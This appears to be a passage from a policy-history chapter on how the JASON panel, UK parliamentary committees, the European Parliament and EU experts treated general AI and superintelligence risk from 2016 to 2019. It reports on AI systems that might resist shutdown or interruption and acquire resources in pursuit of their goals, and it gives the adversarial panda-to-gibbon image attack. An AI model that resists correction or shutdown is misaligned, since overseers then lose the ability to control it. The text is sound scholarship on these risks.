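These documents therefore provide no evidence that the federal government funded the long-term items. It may still have funded some, since the list is selective and would probably not include a small university grant on value learning. But officials who wanted to show progress on the strategy had good reason to mention such work if they knew of it. A general shortage of funds does not explain the gap, since the Congressional Research Service reported that the Defense Department's unclassified spending on AI grew from just over $600 million in the 2016 fiscal year to $927 million in 2020.

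### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

The Defense Department received much blunter advice on existential risk in January 2017. Its research office had asked JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, to explain recent advances in AI and how they related to general AI. The panel wrote in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed".

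JASON described general AI as a small research area that was not advancing quickly, and expected deep learning to affect it only modestly. It also argued that success at hard tasks is a poor sign of general intelligence. In 1997, a *New York Times* article predicted that a computer victory at Go would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo instead won by combining neural networks, a fast search through possible moves, and learning by trial and error.

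Its last reason concerned the word "autonomy", which can mean either setting one's own goals or following complex rules without supervision. Military systems had only the second kind. JASON's examples included a South Korean sentry robot that can demand a password and shoot anyone who gets it wrong. The panel considered such machines "not even a small step" towards autonomy in the sense of setting one's own goals.

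The distinction is useful, but a machine with a badly specified goal can do harm without ever choosing a goal of its own.

JASON's own evidence also made the line between narrow and general AI look less secure. The panel described a DeepMind program that learned 43 Atari video games from the screen pixels and an instruction to maximise its score, and beat human players at about half of them. A single method that handles many tasks was one of the milestones that researchers had suggested to the White House. JASON also discussed a photograph of an accordion player with a bag for tips. No computer of the time could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the bag, but the panel thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so with enough data on human behaviour. The panel also admitted that the successes of deep learning had been "unforeseen" after decades in which neural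 networks were neglected, which gave it reason to be careful about general AI, another neglected field.

### The sources behind "uninformed"

JASON cited no survey for its claim about most computer scientists. It took its definition of general AI from Wikipedia and illustrated the worry with remarks by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Its main authority was a 2016 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, in which a group of prominent researchers saw no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind". The group looked only as far as 2030, so its finding did not rule out a later threat.

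Stuart Russell, one of the better-informed people worried about AI, briefed JASON on the prospects for general intelligence in July 2016. The panel praised his system for detecting secret nuclear tests but did not mention him when it discussed existential threats. JASON treated the 2015 open letter on AI signed by Hawking and Musk as part of a growing public suspicion of the technology. The National Science and Technology Council, however, had quoted the research priorities published with that letter as guidance for federal research. Parker, who co-chaired the council's task force, also briefed JASON.

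On the reliability of existing AI, the panel was far from complacent. It complained that deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, verifiability and accountability. A large network has millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can know how it will respond to every possible input. JASON illustrated this with an experiment by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Let x be a photograph of a panda, as a list of pixel values, and let v be the pattern of changes that pushes the network most directly towards the answer "gibbon". The altered picture is

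x′ = x + 0.007v

To a person, x′ still looks like the same panda, but the network's classification changed from panda, with 57.7 percent confidence, to gibbon, with 99.3 percent.

The Pentagon had taken a question from the open letter and asked JASON whether people could trust AI systems and verify that the systems would do what their makers wanted. The panel replied that methods for verifying AI were "immature", and suspected that the difficulty might be intrinsic to deep neural networks. It therefore accepted one of the main premises of the people it considered uninformed. It recommended building a discipline of AI engineering, but wanted only a "modest" portfolio of research on general AI.

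### How dismissal differs from deferral

In the expected-value formula for the White House argument, p is the probability that the fears are justified. Someone who dismisses the fears as mistaken treats p as zero, or close to it, and can ignore how policies would turn out if the fears were true. Deferring means accepting that the risk may be real but putting off action, which leaves p above zero, so anyone who defers has to explain why waiting is safe.

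Judging general AI to be decades away therefore creates two duties, to watch for signs that it is coming sooner and to start research that may take decades. The council accepted both on paper, with its milestones in one document and its four research tasks in the other. Dismissing general AI, as JASON did, creates neither duty. JASON advised the Pentagon to track the "most dynamic and rapidly advancing areas of AI", and had already concluded that general AI was not one of them. An agency that followed this advice closely might notice a breakthrough in general AI only after it had happened.

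JASON's evidence supported deferring concerns about superintelligence much better than dismissing them. JASON found "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI, which is a reason to think it remote, though developments in the next few years could change that assessment. The finding does not show that people who worry about what happens after such a revolution are confused. The news site Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, went further than JASON by presenting a judgment about the near future as if it had no time limit.

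## The UK parliamentary inquiries of 2016 and 2018

In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted Stephen Hawking's warning about highly intelligent machines, then turned to robots. In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence defined its subject to exclude general AI and wrote in its summary that the real risks were "far more mundane". Unlike JASON, neither committee called fears of superintelligence uninformed. Both had taken oral evidence from Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

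### A forecast that stayed in the transcript

General AI came up in the first question of the Commons inquiry's first hearing, on 24 May 2016. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, noted that Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" while others thought general AI was decades away, and asked where the technology stood. Nick Jennings, who represented a Royal Society working group on machine learning, replied, without giving a date or probability, that general AI was "an extremely long way away" because the science and engineering were so hard.

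Later in the hearing, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute said that, across several surveys, the average AI expert saw perhaps a 10 percent chance of human-level AI in the 2020s and a 50 percent chance by some date between 2040 and 2050. He warned that it was very hard to be confident about any of this. He added that people who chose to work on AI might be optimists, but they knew the technology better than outsiders did.

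The two men disagreed less than it seems, since 2045 is arguably an extremely long way from 2016. The important difference is the 10 percent chance of machines that match people in almost all domains within fourteen years. A government might want to know about that chance even if the most likely date is much later.

Cotton-Barratt told MPs that it was too early for definitive answers to many of the long-term questions and that they should not try to create any. He did not ask for legislation, but he wanted the rules they wrote for current systems to still work if those systems became far more capable, because early arrangements tend to last. He also wanted more research on how to check what a learning system will do. He would have considered such work premature for most technologies, since it is easier to study a machine that exists, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might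 be so extreme.

The committee used his evidence freely in its chapter on ethics and law. It quoted him on why nobody could fully explain AlphaGo's play, on the benefits and privacy costs of AI in medicine, and on the UK's lead in research on the effects of AI. It left out the survey dates, the 10 percent and the advice about writing rules for stronger systems. When it introduced general AI, it reported only a "continuing debate" about whether such a system was possible and when it might arrive. That description is accurate, but it omits the fact that a witness had given the committee numbers.

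The committee quotes Hawking's warning directly after this, but neither endorses nor answers it. The next paragraph explains how robotics differs from AI. In the introduction and the chapter on ethics, the word "superintelligent" appears only in a footnote, in the title of Hawking's article.

### Control without superintelligence

At the hearing, the MP Jim Dowd asked whether the public feared "an entity" that people might be unable to control. Philip Nelson, who chaired the UK's research councils, called such fears understandable but thought people should put them aside if developers could prove that the technology worked and regulators managed it properly. He pointed to driverless cars in California, which had lower accident rates in trials than ordinary cars.

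Those trials are weak evidence about general AI, because nothing about keeping a car in its lane would lead a system to resist its driver. Nelson's condition was also unmet. A few questions later, Jennings said that scientists did not really know how to verify systems that keep adapting, and Nelson agreed that this was "a fundamental problem in science".

The committee took the verification problem seriously. Its report noted that DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people repeatedly interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The Future of Humanity Institute had raised this problem, among others, with the White House, but the MPs presented the work as an example of progress in making software reliable. They did not explain why a system might learn to resist interruption, so readers would have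 had little reason to connect the kill switch with Hawking's warning.

The committee thought it too soon to regulate AI as a whole but wanted scrutiny of its ethical, legal and social effects to begin immediately. The issues it listed for continued monitoring were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. It did not list long-term risk, although it had observed in its introduction that policymakers tend to understand new technologies "too late in the day" to influence them much.

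The Future of Humanity Institute and three allied organisations had asked for a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to study "recent and potential developments" and advise the government on any regulation required "on limits to its progression". The MPs did not say which limits they had in mind, but such a body could have brought superintelligence back into discussion by considering whether developers should refrain from building some kinds of AI.

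Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair when the report came out, played down the more dramatic possibilities. UK Tech News (2016) quoted her as saying that AI "has some way to go" before it resembles the robots in *Star Wars*, though she added that science fiction was slowly becoming fact.

During the inquiry, the business department told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the government had a role in "managing and mitigating any risks that might arise" from AI. It promised to work with the national academies, the Government Office for Science and others on ethics and governance. The committee published the government's reply as a special report in January 2017. The day after publication, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired a project on data governance, welcomed the government's signal that it would use expertise to find the right principles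 and regulation for AI. Their statement, issued by the Royal Society (2017), discusses data-driven technology in phones, smart meters and toys.

The Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence*, a 2016 paper on the use of AI in making decisions, does not mention general AI or superintelligence because it aimed to look only three to five years ahead. It presents the views of the chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, not settled policy, although the digital minister, Matt Hancock, wrote the foreword. Walport did describe an everyday way for officials to lose control of a decision. An official who never questions a program's advice has in effect let the program decide, but one who overrules it may look reckless if things go badly.

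### The Lords confine their report to narrow AI

In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed its own committee, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, to study what progress in AI would mean for the economy and society and which ethical questions it raised. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December. Its members learned to program a neural network and visited DeepMind and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which studies the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades.

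In paragraphs 14 and 15 of the first chapter, the peers distinguished general from narrow AI in the usual way. In paragraph 16 they said that "artificial intelligence" in the rest of the report means narrow AI "unless explicitly stated otherwise".

The definition of AI in the Lords report limits its later proposals to narrow AI. These include five ethical principles for AI and a global summit to agree international norms for its design, development, regulation and deployment. The White House had also set general AI aside, but it gave an argument that readers could examine. The Lords report excludes general AI mainly by definition, which anyone who skipped the first chapter could easily miss.

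The peers said they had restricted themselves to narrow AI because it had progressed a great deal and would probably have the greatest impact on people's lives, while there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI.

The footnote to the second claim cites one source, the written evidence of Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. He was well qualified to judge, and his view matches what the professional societies of AI researchers had told the White House. But the committee received 223 submissions and did not indicate how many of the other contributors agreed with him, or explain what would count as progress. In its own history of the field, it wrote that deep learning had beaten older algorithms at many tasks, including image and speech recognition. This resembles the unification of methods, a milestone researchers had suggested to the White House. Deep learning did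 not amount to general AI, but its success makes the claim of "little to no progress" open to dispute.

Even if Wooldridge was right about the past, slow progress up to 2018 is weak evidence about the decades ahead. The peers seem to have relied partly on the field's history of disappointment. They recalled that some experts in the 1960s expected to solve machine intelligence "within a generation". They also described the "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and warned that the excitement of 2018 was also unlikely to last indefinitely.

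But the peers' account was fairer than the White House's list of failed predictions. In a footnote, they credited Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, with showing that later writers had exaggerated the hype of that period and that many computer scientists of the time had made much more moderate predictions. If he is right, the record of failed predictions is a weaker reason to discount what experts say about general AI.

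### The distraction argument

Superintelligence next appears in paragraph 43, in a chapter on what the public knows and thinks about AI. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported that many AI researchers and others connected with AI development thought the public had an unduly negative view of the technology, and blamed Hollywood and sensational journalism. Witnesses said such portrayals frightened people and also drew attention away from more immediate risks and towards threats that were "still remote", such as superintelligent general AI.

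Spelled out, the distraction argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is remote.
2. Public and political attention is limited, so attention to superintelligence comes at the expense of other AI risks.
3. AI already causes harm, or soon will, that people could reduce if they paid attention to it.
4. Talk of superintelligence therefore does damage now, even if the danger is real in the long run.

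The second premise is the one that makes this different from simply calling superintelligence remote. Let T be the total attention that people give to AI risks, S the part that goes to superintelligence and M the part that goes to immediate problems, so that

M = T − S

If the total attention paid to AI is fixed, any increase in attention to superintelligence reduces attention to other AI issues by the same amount. But if stories about superintelligence attract people who would otherwise have ignored AI, the total also grows, and attention to other issues need not fall.

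Sarah O'Connor, the employment correspondent of the *Financial Times*, told the peers that an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks. This suggests that total attention to AI can grow, but it does not show whether the extra readers go on to learn about bias and privacy or read only about killer robots. The distraction argument depends largely on how attention to one risk affects attention to another, and the committee cited no study of this.

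The distraction argument, which assumes that concern about superintelligence draws effort away from immediate problems, also fits poorly with the White House's reason for deferral. If work on present-day safety is the best preparation for superintelligence, people who fear superintelligence have a strong reason to demand more of that work, and their concern should help with immediate problems.

The peers attributed the argument to witnesses. Their footnote cites only John Naughton, an emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, though others may have agreed. Naughton's expertise bears mainly on public attention, so Walsh is the only AI researcher cited for the claim that superintelligence was remote.

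The next paragraph of the report describes a separate concern, that public fear would hold back AI. Some witnesses worried that AI might meet the kind of hostility that genetically modified crops met in the 1990s and 2000s, and wanted the public to hear a more positive account of its benefits. The distraction argument is about people whom AI may already be harming, and someone could accept it while wanting the public to be more worried about AI.

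Some witnesses also blamed researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič wrote that scientists often exaggerated AI's potential in order to win prestigious grants. David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the press but held AI researchers ultimately responsible for clarity.

### How far the peers adopted it

In paragraph 50, the committee concluded that media coverage of AI was important but could occasionally be sensationalist. It said the government should build public trust and explain the risks, without interfering in the coverage or trying to promote an entirely positive view of AI. The committee did not repeat the claim that superintelligence was a remote threat that distracted people from closer ones. It also rejected the publicity campaign that some of the worried witnesses might have liked.

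In the report's summary, the peers wrote more bluntly that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed "the prospects of superintelligent machines", but believed that the real opportunities and risks were of a "far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

Here the committee adopted the priority that the distraction argument recommends, but it did not claim that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from anything. In one respect it went further than Naughton and Walsh. A remote threat can still be real, but contrasting superintelligence with "the real" risks suggests that it is not one of them. Perhaps the peers meant only that it was not a near-term risk, but the plainest reading of the sentence is closer to dismissing the risk than to deferring it.

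The report lacks the analysis needed to support such a judgment. Its chapter on mitigating the risks of AI has sections on legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. The table of contents lists no chapter or section on general AI, superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI systems.

### Whose evidence reached the report

According to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, Wendy Hall, who had co-chaired the government's review of the AI industry, answered the inquiry's first eight questions alongside Bostrom and Wooldridge. Bostrom was the best-known advocate of taking superintelligence seriously, and the peers would later use Wooldridge's evidence to leave general AI out.

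The committee defined general AI and discussed public fears of superintelligence in its first two chapters. It relied there on Wooldridge's written evidence and summarised Hall's review, which had made 18 recommendations for growing the UK's AI industry, but it did not cite Bostrom. It reported that some witnesses thought superintelligence was a distraction, without explaining why anyone thought it was dangerous. A sentence on badly specified goals would have shown that the concern did not come only from Hollywood films.

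The Oxford and Cambridge risk centres appear in the report in connection with fraud. The peers opened with an imaginary day in a life full of AI, during which an email that seems to come from a partner asks for bank details but is probably fake. The footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 26 experts, which the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had published with OpenAI and others. It warned that AI could automate fraudulent emails tailored to individual victims. In its summary, the committee addressed the broader concern about misuse by recommending that research funders require applicants to show awareness of how others might misuse their work.

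So two institutes known for studying threats to humanity's survival had helped produce the kind of near-term warning the committee wanted. This shows that the same researchers could work on both kinds of risk, though one case does not refute the distraction argument, which is mainly about public attention.

In November 2017 Lord St John of Bletso asked about a different long-term threat, quantum computers, which can factorise large numbers quickly enough to undermine much modern cryptography. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London thought the danger was several years away, and took some comfort from the many research groups and government officials already working on cryptography that would withstand it. He did not suggest that this work distracted anyone from current cyberattacks. The comparison with general AI is imperfect, because cryptographers knew precisely which calculation they had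 to worry about, and nobody had an equally clear account of how general AI would work. Still, it shows that officials were willing to fund work on a threat before it arrived.

At the same session Viscount Ridley asked what to make of alarming predictions that had not come true. He remembered "blood-curdling presentations", 10 or 15 years earlier, about viruses that would make computing impossible. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute replied that government bodies deserved some credit for persuading major industries to improve their defences. Ridley suggested that he owed his safety to Apple, and Briers said that Apple and government bodies had probably both helped. His answer complicates arguments that cite past false alarms, because a predicted harm may not happen if people act on the warning.

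### The government's reply and the Lords debate

The government replied on 28 June 2018 (UK Government, *AI in the UK*, 2018). The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) described AI as an "enabling and exponential group of technologies" that could raise productivity and speed up innovation. It did not address what exponential improvement might mean for human control. The government did, however, plan well ahead for AI's benefits. The first AI "mission" that the prime minister had announced aimed to transform the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030, the earliest date in the White House's range for general AI.

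The committee's recommendation on media coverage and public trust arose from the passage on distraction, so it gave ministers an obvious opportunity to discuss superintelligence. The government did not mention the subject in its answer. It promised to work towards "a more constructive narrative around AI" and to help shift the debate in a "healthier and more productive direction". This fits poorly with the peers' advice not to promote an entirely positive view. They had also asked the government to explain the risks, but it named none in its answer to this recommendation.

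The peers and the government disagreed more openly about present-day systems. The peers considered it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. They accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until researchers found a solution. The government answered that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the development of AI, and that transparency was sometimes "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. It wanted to balance transparency against the benefits of using AI. This disagreement also matters for long-term risk, because work on present-day safety can prepare a country for more capable systems only if the government is willing to insist on it when that means giving up some of AI's benefits.

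The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy put much of its hope in new institutions: an Office for AI, an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It expected the Centre to keep governance in line with public concerns about data-driven technologies and to give businesses more certainty about how they could use data. The Commons committee had wanted a body that would also advise on limits to AI's progress.

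The House of Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the business minister Lord Henley acknowledged that Clement-Jones had given the government "a mixed scorecard" but had called its work a good start. He said the government had replied to the committee "within the appropriate number of weeks". The reply had taken 73 days, somewhat longer than the two months governments aim for. As evidence of progress since then, Henley cited the announcement of a chair for the AI Council, which the government had yet to set up. He said the last of the five threads in Clement-Jones's speech, the ethical development of AI, tied the others together.

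## The European Parliament's robotics resolution and its 2018 essays on fear of AI

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament (MEP) from Luxembourg, proposed a warning that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades and perhaps endanger human survival. The robotics resolution that the Parliament adopted in February 2017 gave a vaguer date and omitted the possible threat to humanity. A year later the Parliament's research service published four essays with conflicting views on whether people should fear AI.

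### From 63 words to 16

Delvaux was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through committee. In English, recital I of the European Parliament's draft report has 63 words, while its successor, recital P of the resolution, has 16.

| Element | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI could surpass human intellectual capacity | Same |
| Certainty | "ultimately there is a possibility" | Same |
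| Date | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Condition | "if not prepared for" | Cut |
| Control | A challenge to humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" | Cut |
| Destiny | Perhaps also to its capacity "to be in charge of its own destiny" | Cut |
| Survival | Perhaps also to its capacity "to ensure the survival of the species" | Cut |

The removal of the reference to survival is the most striking change, but removing the words "if not prepared for" mattered more for policy, because they made the recital an argument for acting early. Without them, the recital describes a possibility but gives no reason to act on it.

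Delvaux treated a few decades as the time available to prepare for general AI. The White House report also put general AI decades away, but gave it little role in current policy.

### Five amendments and no reasons

In October 2016 members of the Legal Affairs Committee and other MEPs proposed five different changes to the recital:

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to delete it.
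- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep "a few decades" but cut everything about preparation, control and survival.
- Angel Dzhambazki wanted to replace "if not prepared for" with "if not closely monitored" and place the challenge "at some future point".
- Notis Marias wanted to say that AI could surpass people "to some degree".
- Delvaux herself wanted to replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" and keep the rest.

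The final wording looks like a compromise because it combines Delvaux's change to the date with Voss's cut. The European Parliament's list of amendments includes no reasons for any of the five proposals, and the opinions of the six other committees that commented on the draft do not explain the cut either. Scepticism about the date cannot explain Voss's proposal, because he did not change the date.

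The committee also dropped Delvaux's prediction of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and a remark about robots that might one day become self-aware, so it removed speculative hopes as well as speculative fears. But it also removed a recital about faulty code and hacked robots, which were hardly speculative in 2016, and adopted a text from Schaake and van Miltenburg on developers' legal liability. It added that legislators should consider the implications of AI "without stifling innovation". These edits suggest that members wanted a less alarming, more legal document. They are only weak evidence that the committee considered and rejected superintelligence.

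The committee approved the text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The shortened recital already appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), so it was shortened before the text reached the full chamber. The controversy in the full chamber was about employment. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) reports Delvaux's disappointment that a "right-wing coalition" had refused to consider possible job losses. The chamber deleted a recital on that subject, and the sentence about superhuman AI moved from recital Q to recital P.

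### Control in the numbered paragraphs

The Commission has to respond to a resolution's requests but not to its recitals. None of the requests on general principles or research refers to AI that surpasses people, but two are similar to text the committee had cut.

In paragraph 3 the Parliament calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Read literally, this is a very demanding standard that would cover a superintelligent system. The rest of the paragraph suggests that members had more ordinary machines in mind. It begins with a sentence from the industry committee about robots complementing human abilities, and ends by discussing the emotional attachment that children and elderly people may form to robots.

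In paragraph 7, Parliament asks the Commission and member states to stimulate research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". Delvaux had asked in her draft for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their results, to identify the "real risks". The final request therefore looks further ahead, even though the recital that would have justified it had been weakened. Parliament also calls for a public dialogue on the consequences of the technology "as soon as possible", a phrase that came from the employment committee, which was mainly worried about work and wages.

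The civil liberties committee came closest to addressing loss of control. It said, by 47 votes to none with 2 abstentions, that AI capable of "evolving to self-modify" should be subject to robust principles, for example that a robot must obey people and remain under their control. The Legal Affairs Committee's recital on Asimov's laws covers robots with "built-in autonomy and self-learning", but not self-modifying ones. It directs the laws at designers and operators because nobody can convert them into machine code. This is sensible, but it does not explain how a designer would make a self-modifying system obey.

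A charter attached to the committee's report tells designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". This helps with a faulty care robot, but would help less with a system that had an incentive to stop people from using the switch.

The Parliament also weakened its request for an institution that might have monitored such problems. Delvaux's draft called for a European agency for robotics and AI that would report to the Parliament every year on the latest developments. The resolution only asks the Commission to "consider the designation" of one.

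### The Commission's reply and strategy

Parltrack, a website that tracks EU procedures, lists the Commission's formal response to the resolution as SP(2017)310. The recital contained no request, so the Commission could respond to every request in the resolution without taking a view on superhuman AI. If Parliament had used the resolution to ask the Commission to prepare for such AI, Article 225 would have required the Commission to give reasons for declining to propose a law.

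The European Commission's public comments were friendly and dealt with other matters. A speech to MEPs, reproduced in the Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), welcomed the committee's initiative as timely. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, praised the European Parliament's report for its treatment of legal questions. He also pointed to SPARC, a public-private robotics partnership the Commission had already set up, which looked into ethics and law as well as technology.

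The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. It opened by saying that AI was already part of people's lives and "not science fiction". The strategy aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and provide an ethical and legal framework. The Commission wanted public and private investment to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020 and promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018. Preparing for AI that surpassed human intelligence was not one of the strategy's aims, although the Parliament had acknowledged the possibility fourteen months earlier.

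### Four answers to one question

The Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, took up the subject more directly in a workshop on 19 October 2017 about whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish MEP, had requested the workshop. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the opening lecture. The four speakers who followed him then wrote the essays in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018).

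Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, gave the most sceptical answer. Epthinktank (2017), the research service's blog, summarised his position at the workshop: AI does not have the general intelligence to pose a significant threat to humanity, and never will. In the essay, which also appears in Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), in *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, the collection's Spanish edition, he complained that the debate seldom included the people who build AI. He offered three "laws" that summarised, in simplified form, decades of research:

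- **Challenges produce intelligence.** A system improves only if people give it harder and more varied problems and keep the algorithms that solve them. A police number plate reader that could rewrite its own code would gain nothing from doing so, because number plates never demand more of it.
- **Intelligence needs the right structure.** A trillion simulated neurons are not automatically cleverer than the hundred billion in a human brain. Vision, movement and memory each need their own design.
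- **Intelligence needs thorough testing.** The more complex a system is, the longer it takes to check that each change is an improvement.

The first law is a good reason not to fear that a number plate reader will become superintelligent by accident. It is a much weaker reason not to fear laboratories that set out to build general AI, because they supply the challenges and rewards on purpose. A program can even supply its own challenges. In the week of the workshop, DeepMind published results for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. This worked only within one game, but Bentley conceded that AI would become as intelligent as people pushed it to be. That implies general AI depends on effort, which does not support his claim that it will never exist.

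The DeepMind program that JASON described was also an exception to his second law, because it used one method to learn dozens of Atari games.

Bentley added that even a superintelligent system would have no reason to harm people. He expected people to shape AI to their needs as they had shaped crops, livestock and pets, and observed that cats and dogs are not plotting to kill anyone. But people were far more intelligent than the animals they bred, and the worry about superintelligence is that AI would be more intelligent than people.

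Bentley criticized the belief that an AI system might break loose and become superintelligent, citing the work of Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, as an example. Häggström had asked in *Should apocalyptic AI scenarios be taken seriously?* (June 2017) whether people could assume they would stay in control once they were no longer the most intelligent creatures on the planet. His essay for the Parliament draws on a theory from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a sufficiently capable system with almost any final goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both make the goal easier to reach. If they are right, such a system could be dangerous without being hostile, and Bentley's point about hostility misses that danger.

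Häggström also objected to the terms of the event because he considered optimism and pessimism "biased distortions of the evidence at hand", as he recalled in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI* (Häggström, 2024). The only optimism he was willing to call rational in 2017 was the working assumption that people's actions today may affect the chances of a good future.

In *Scaling Up Humanity*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, defended "conditional optimism" about AI. The essay opens with experts' disagreements about human-level AI. Some expected it within a few decades and others much later, and the effects they predicted ranged from extreme benefit to human extinction. Brundage thought AI could help to solve complex problems and make some decisions less prejudiced, but only if people managed its risks. He had also written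 about such risks as first author of the report on malicious uses of AI that the Lords cited.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who soon joined the EU's expert group on AI, wanted the EU to draw up an AI charter and work towards a global one. He feared that countries would compete by lowering their safety standards, that they would start an arms race in AI weapons, and that technology would develop faster than the institutions meant to govern it. His most unusual proposal addressed another long-term risk, that conscious machines might suffer. He wanted to ban research that aims to create such machines or risks doing so.

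### Balance without a verdict

The research service described the essays as "diverging perspectives", and a disclaimer states that they do not necessarily reflect the Parliament's official position. Philip Boucher, the STOA official who wrote the introduction, let the authors write as they chose and said that no discipline had a monopoly on wisdom. He thought that any single rational view of AI would be more nuanced than unrestrained optimism or paralysing fear. Until people knew more about AI's effects, he wanted them to have places to observe, reflect and debate, and to prepare responses if necessary.

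Boucher deferred the question because experts disagree, but did not say what evidence would settle the dispute or when to stop waiting for it. The White House had at least asked for a list of milestones.

Each discipline has one representative, and the only computer scientist dismisses the danger, so a legislator could easily conclude that the technical experts were calm and the people who worried were outsiders. In fact, Stuart Russell and the founders of DeepMind were among those who took the risk seriously. The authors were less evenly divided about policy than about superintelligence. Brundage, Häggström and Metzinger all thought, for different reasons, that people should act early to influence how AI developed.

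The presentation was not entirely neutral either. In her foreword, Giménez Barbat warned against legislating for problems that do not exist. As an example of exaggerated fear, she gave the idea that a superintelligence would inevitably turn on humanity, though few of the people worried about superintelligence thought this inevitable. *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2018), the announcement of the essays, opened with an endorsement that called many hopes and fears about AI "barely grounded in reality".

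An MEP deciding what to do while the experts disagreed still needed to know which mistake would be worse, too much optimism or too much pessimism. Häggström took up that question in 2024. Too much optimism may lead decision-makers to press ahead recklessly with unsafe technology, while too much pessimism may lead people to give up, though the extra caution it produces is less obviously catastrophic. He distinguished pessimism about solving the technical problem of alignment from pessimism about whether people can agree not to build dangerous AI. The second worried him more because it can be self-fulfilling. Developers who expect their rivals to race have less reason to hold back.

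A year after the essays appeared, Boucher (2019) took a firmer line on the distant future in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for the Parliament. He contrasted existing AI that helps to diagnose cancer with self-replicating robots that might have extreme consequences "centuries from now", and called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future". They were easier to dismiss than the possibility in Delvaux's draft, which involved no self-replicating robots and might be only a few decades away.

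## The EU expert group's ethics guidelines, draft and final

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) explained in a footnote to its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) how general AI might abandon human values even if its designers had been careful. The group dropped this explanation from the final guidelines of April 2019 and called for "regular assessments" of long-term concerns. Between the two versions, the public submitted more than 500 comments, and the group's members argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting.

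### Three speculative dangers

The draft's first chapter, on ethical principles, lists five "critical concerns". Four involve technology already in use or development in 2018: automatic identification without consent, AI systems that people mistake for humans, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and weapons that select their own targets. The fifth, in section 5.5, is headed "Potential longer-term concerns". The group said its members had not agreed on how far any of the five areas raised concerns. It added a second warning only to section 5.5, calling that section "highly controversial".

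The section opens by conceding that all current AI is confined to particular domains and needs skilled people to specify its targets. Looking further ahead, the group identified concerns that were "by their very nature speculative". It wrote that their probability might be very low but that some of them could do very great harm. It gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

- **Artificial consciousness.** This means AI systems with subjective experience. The group admitted that there was no widely accepted theory of consciousness, but feared that conscious machines might suffer on a large scale and might need rights. It noted that laboratories in France, Japan and the United States already aimed to build them.
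- **Artificial moral agents.** These systems would reach their own moral judgments and act on them, which no existing system could do. The group thought they might make it harder to keep people responsible for what machines do, and might threaten human self-determination.
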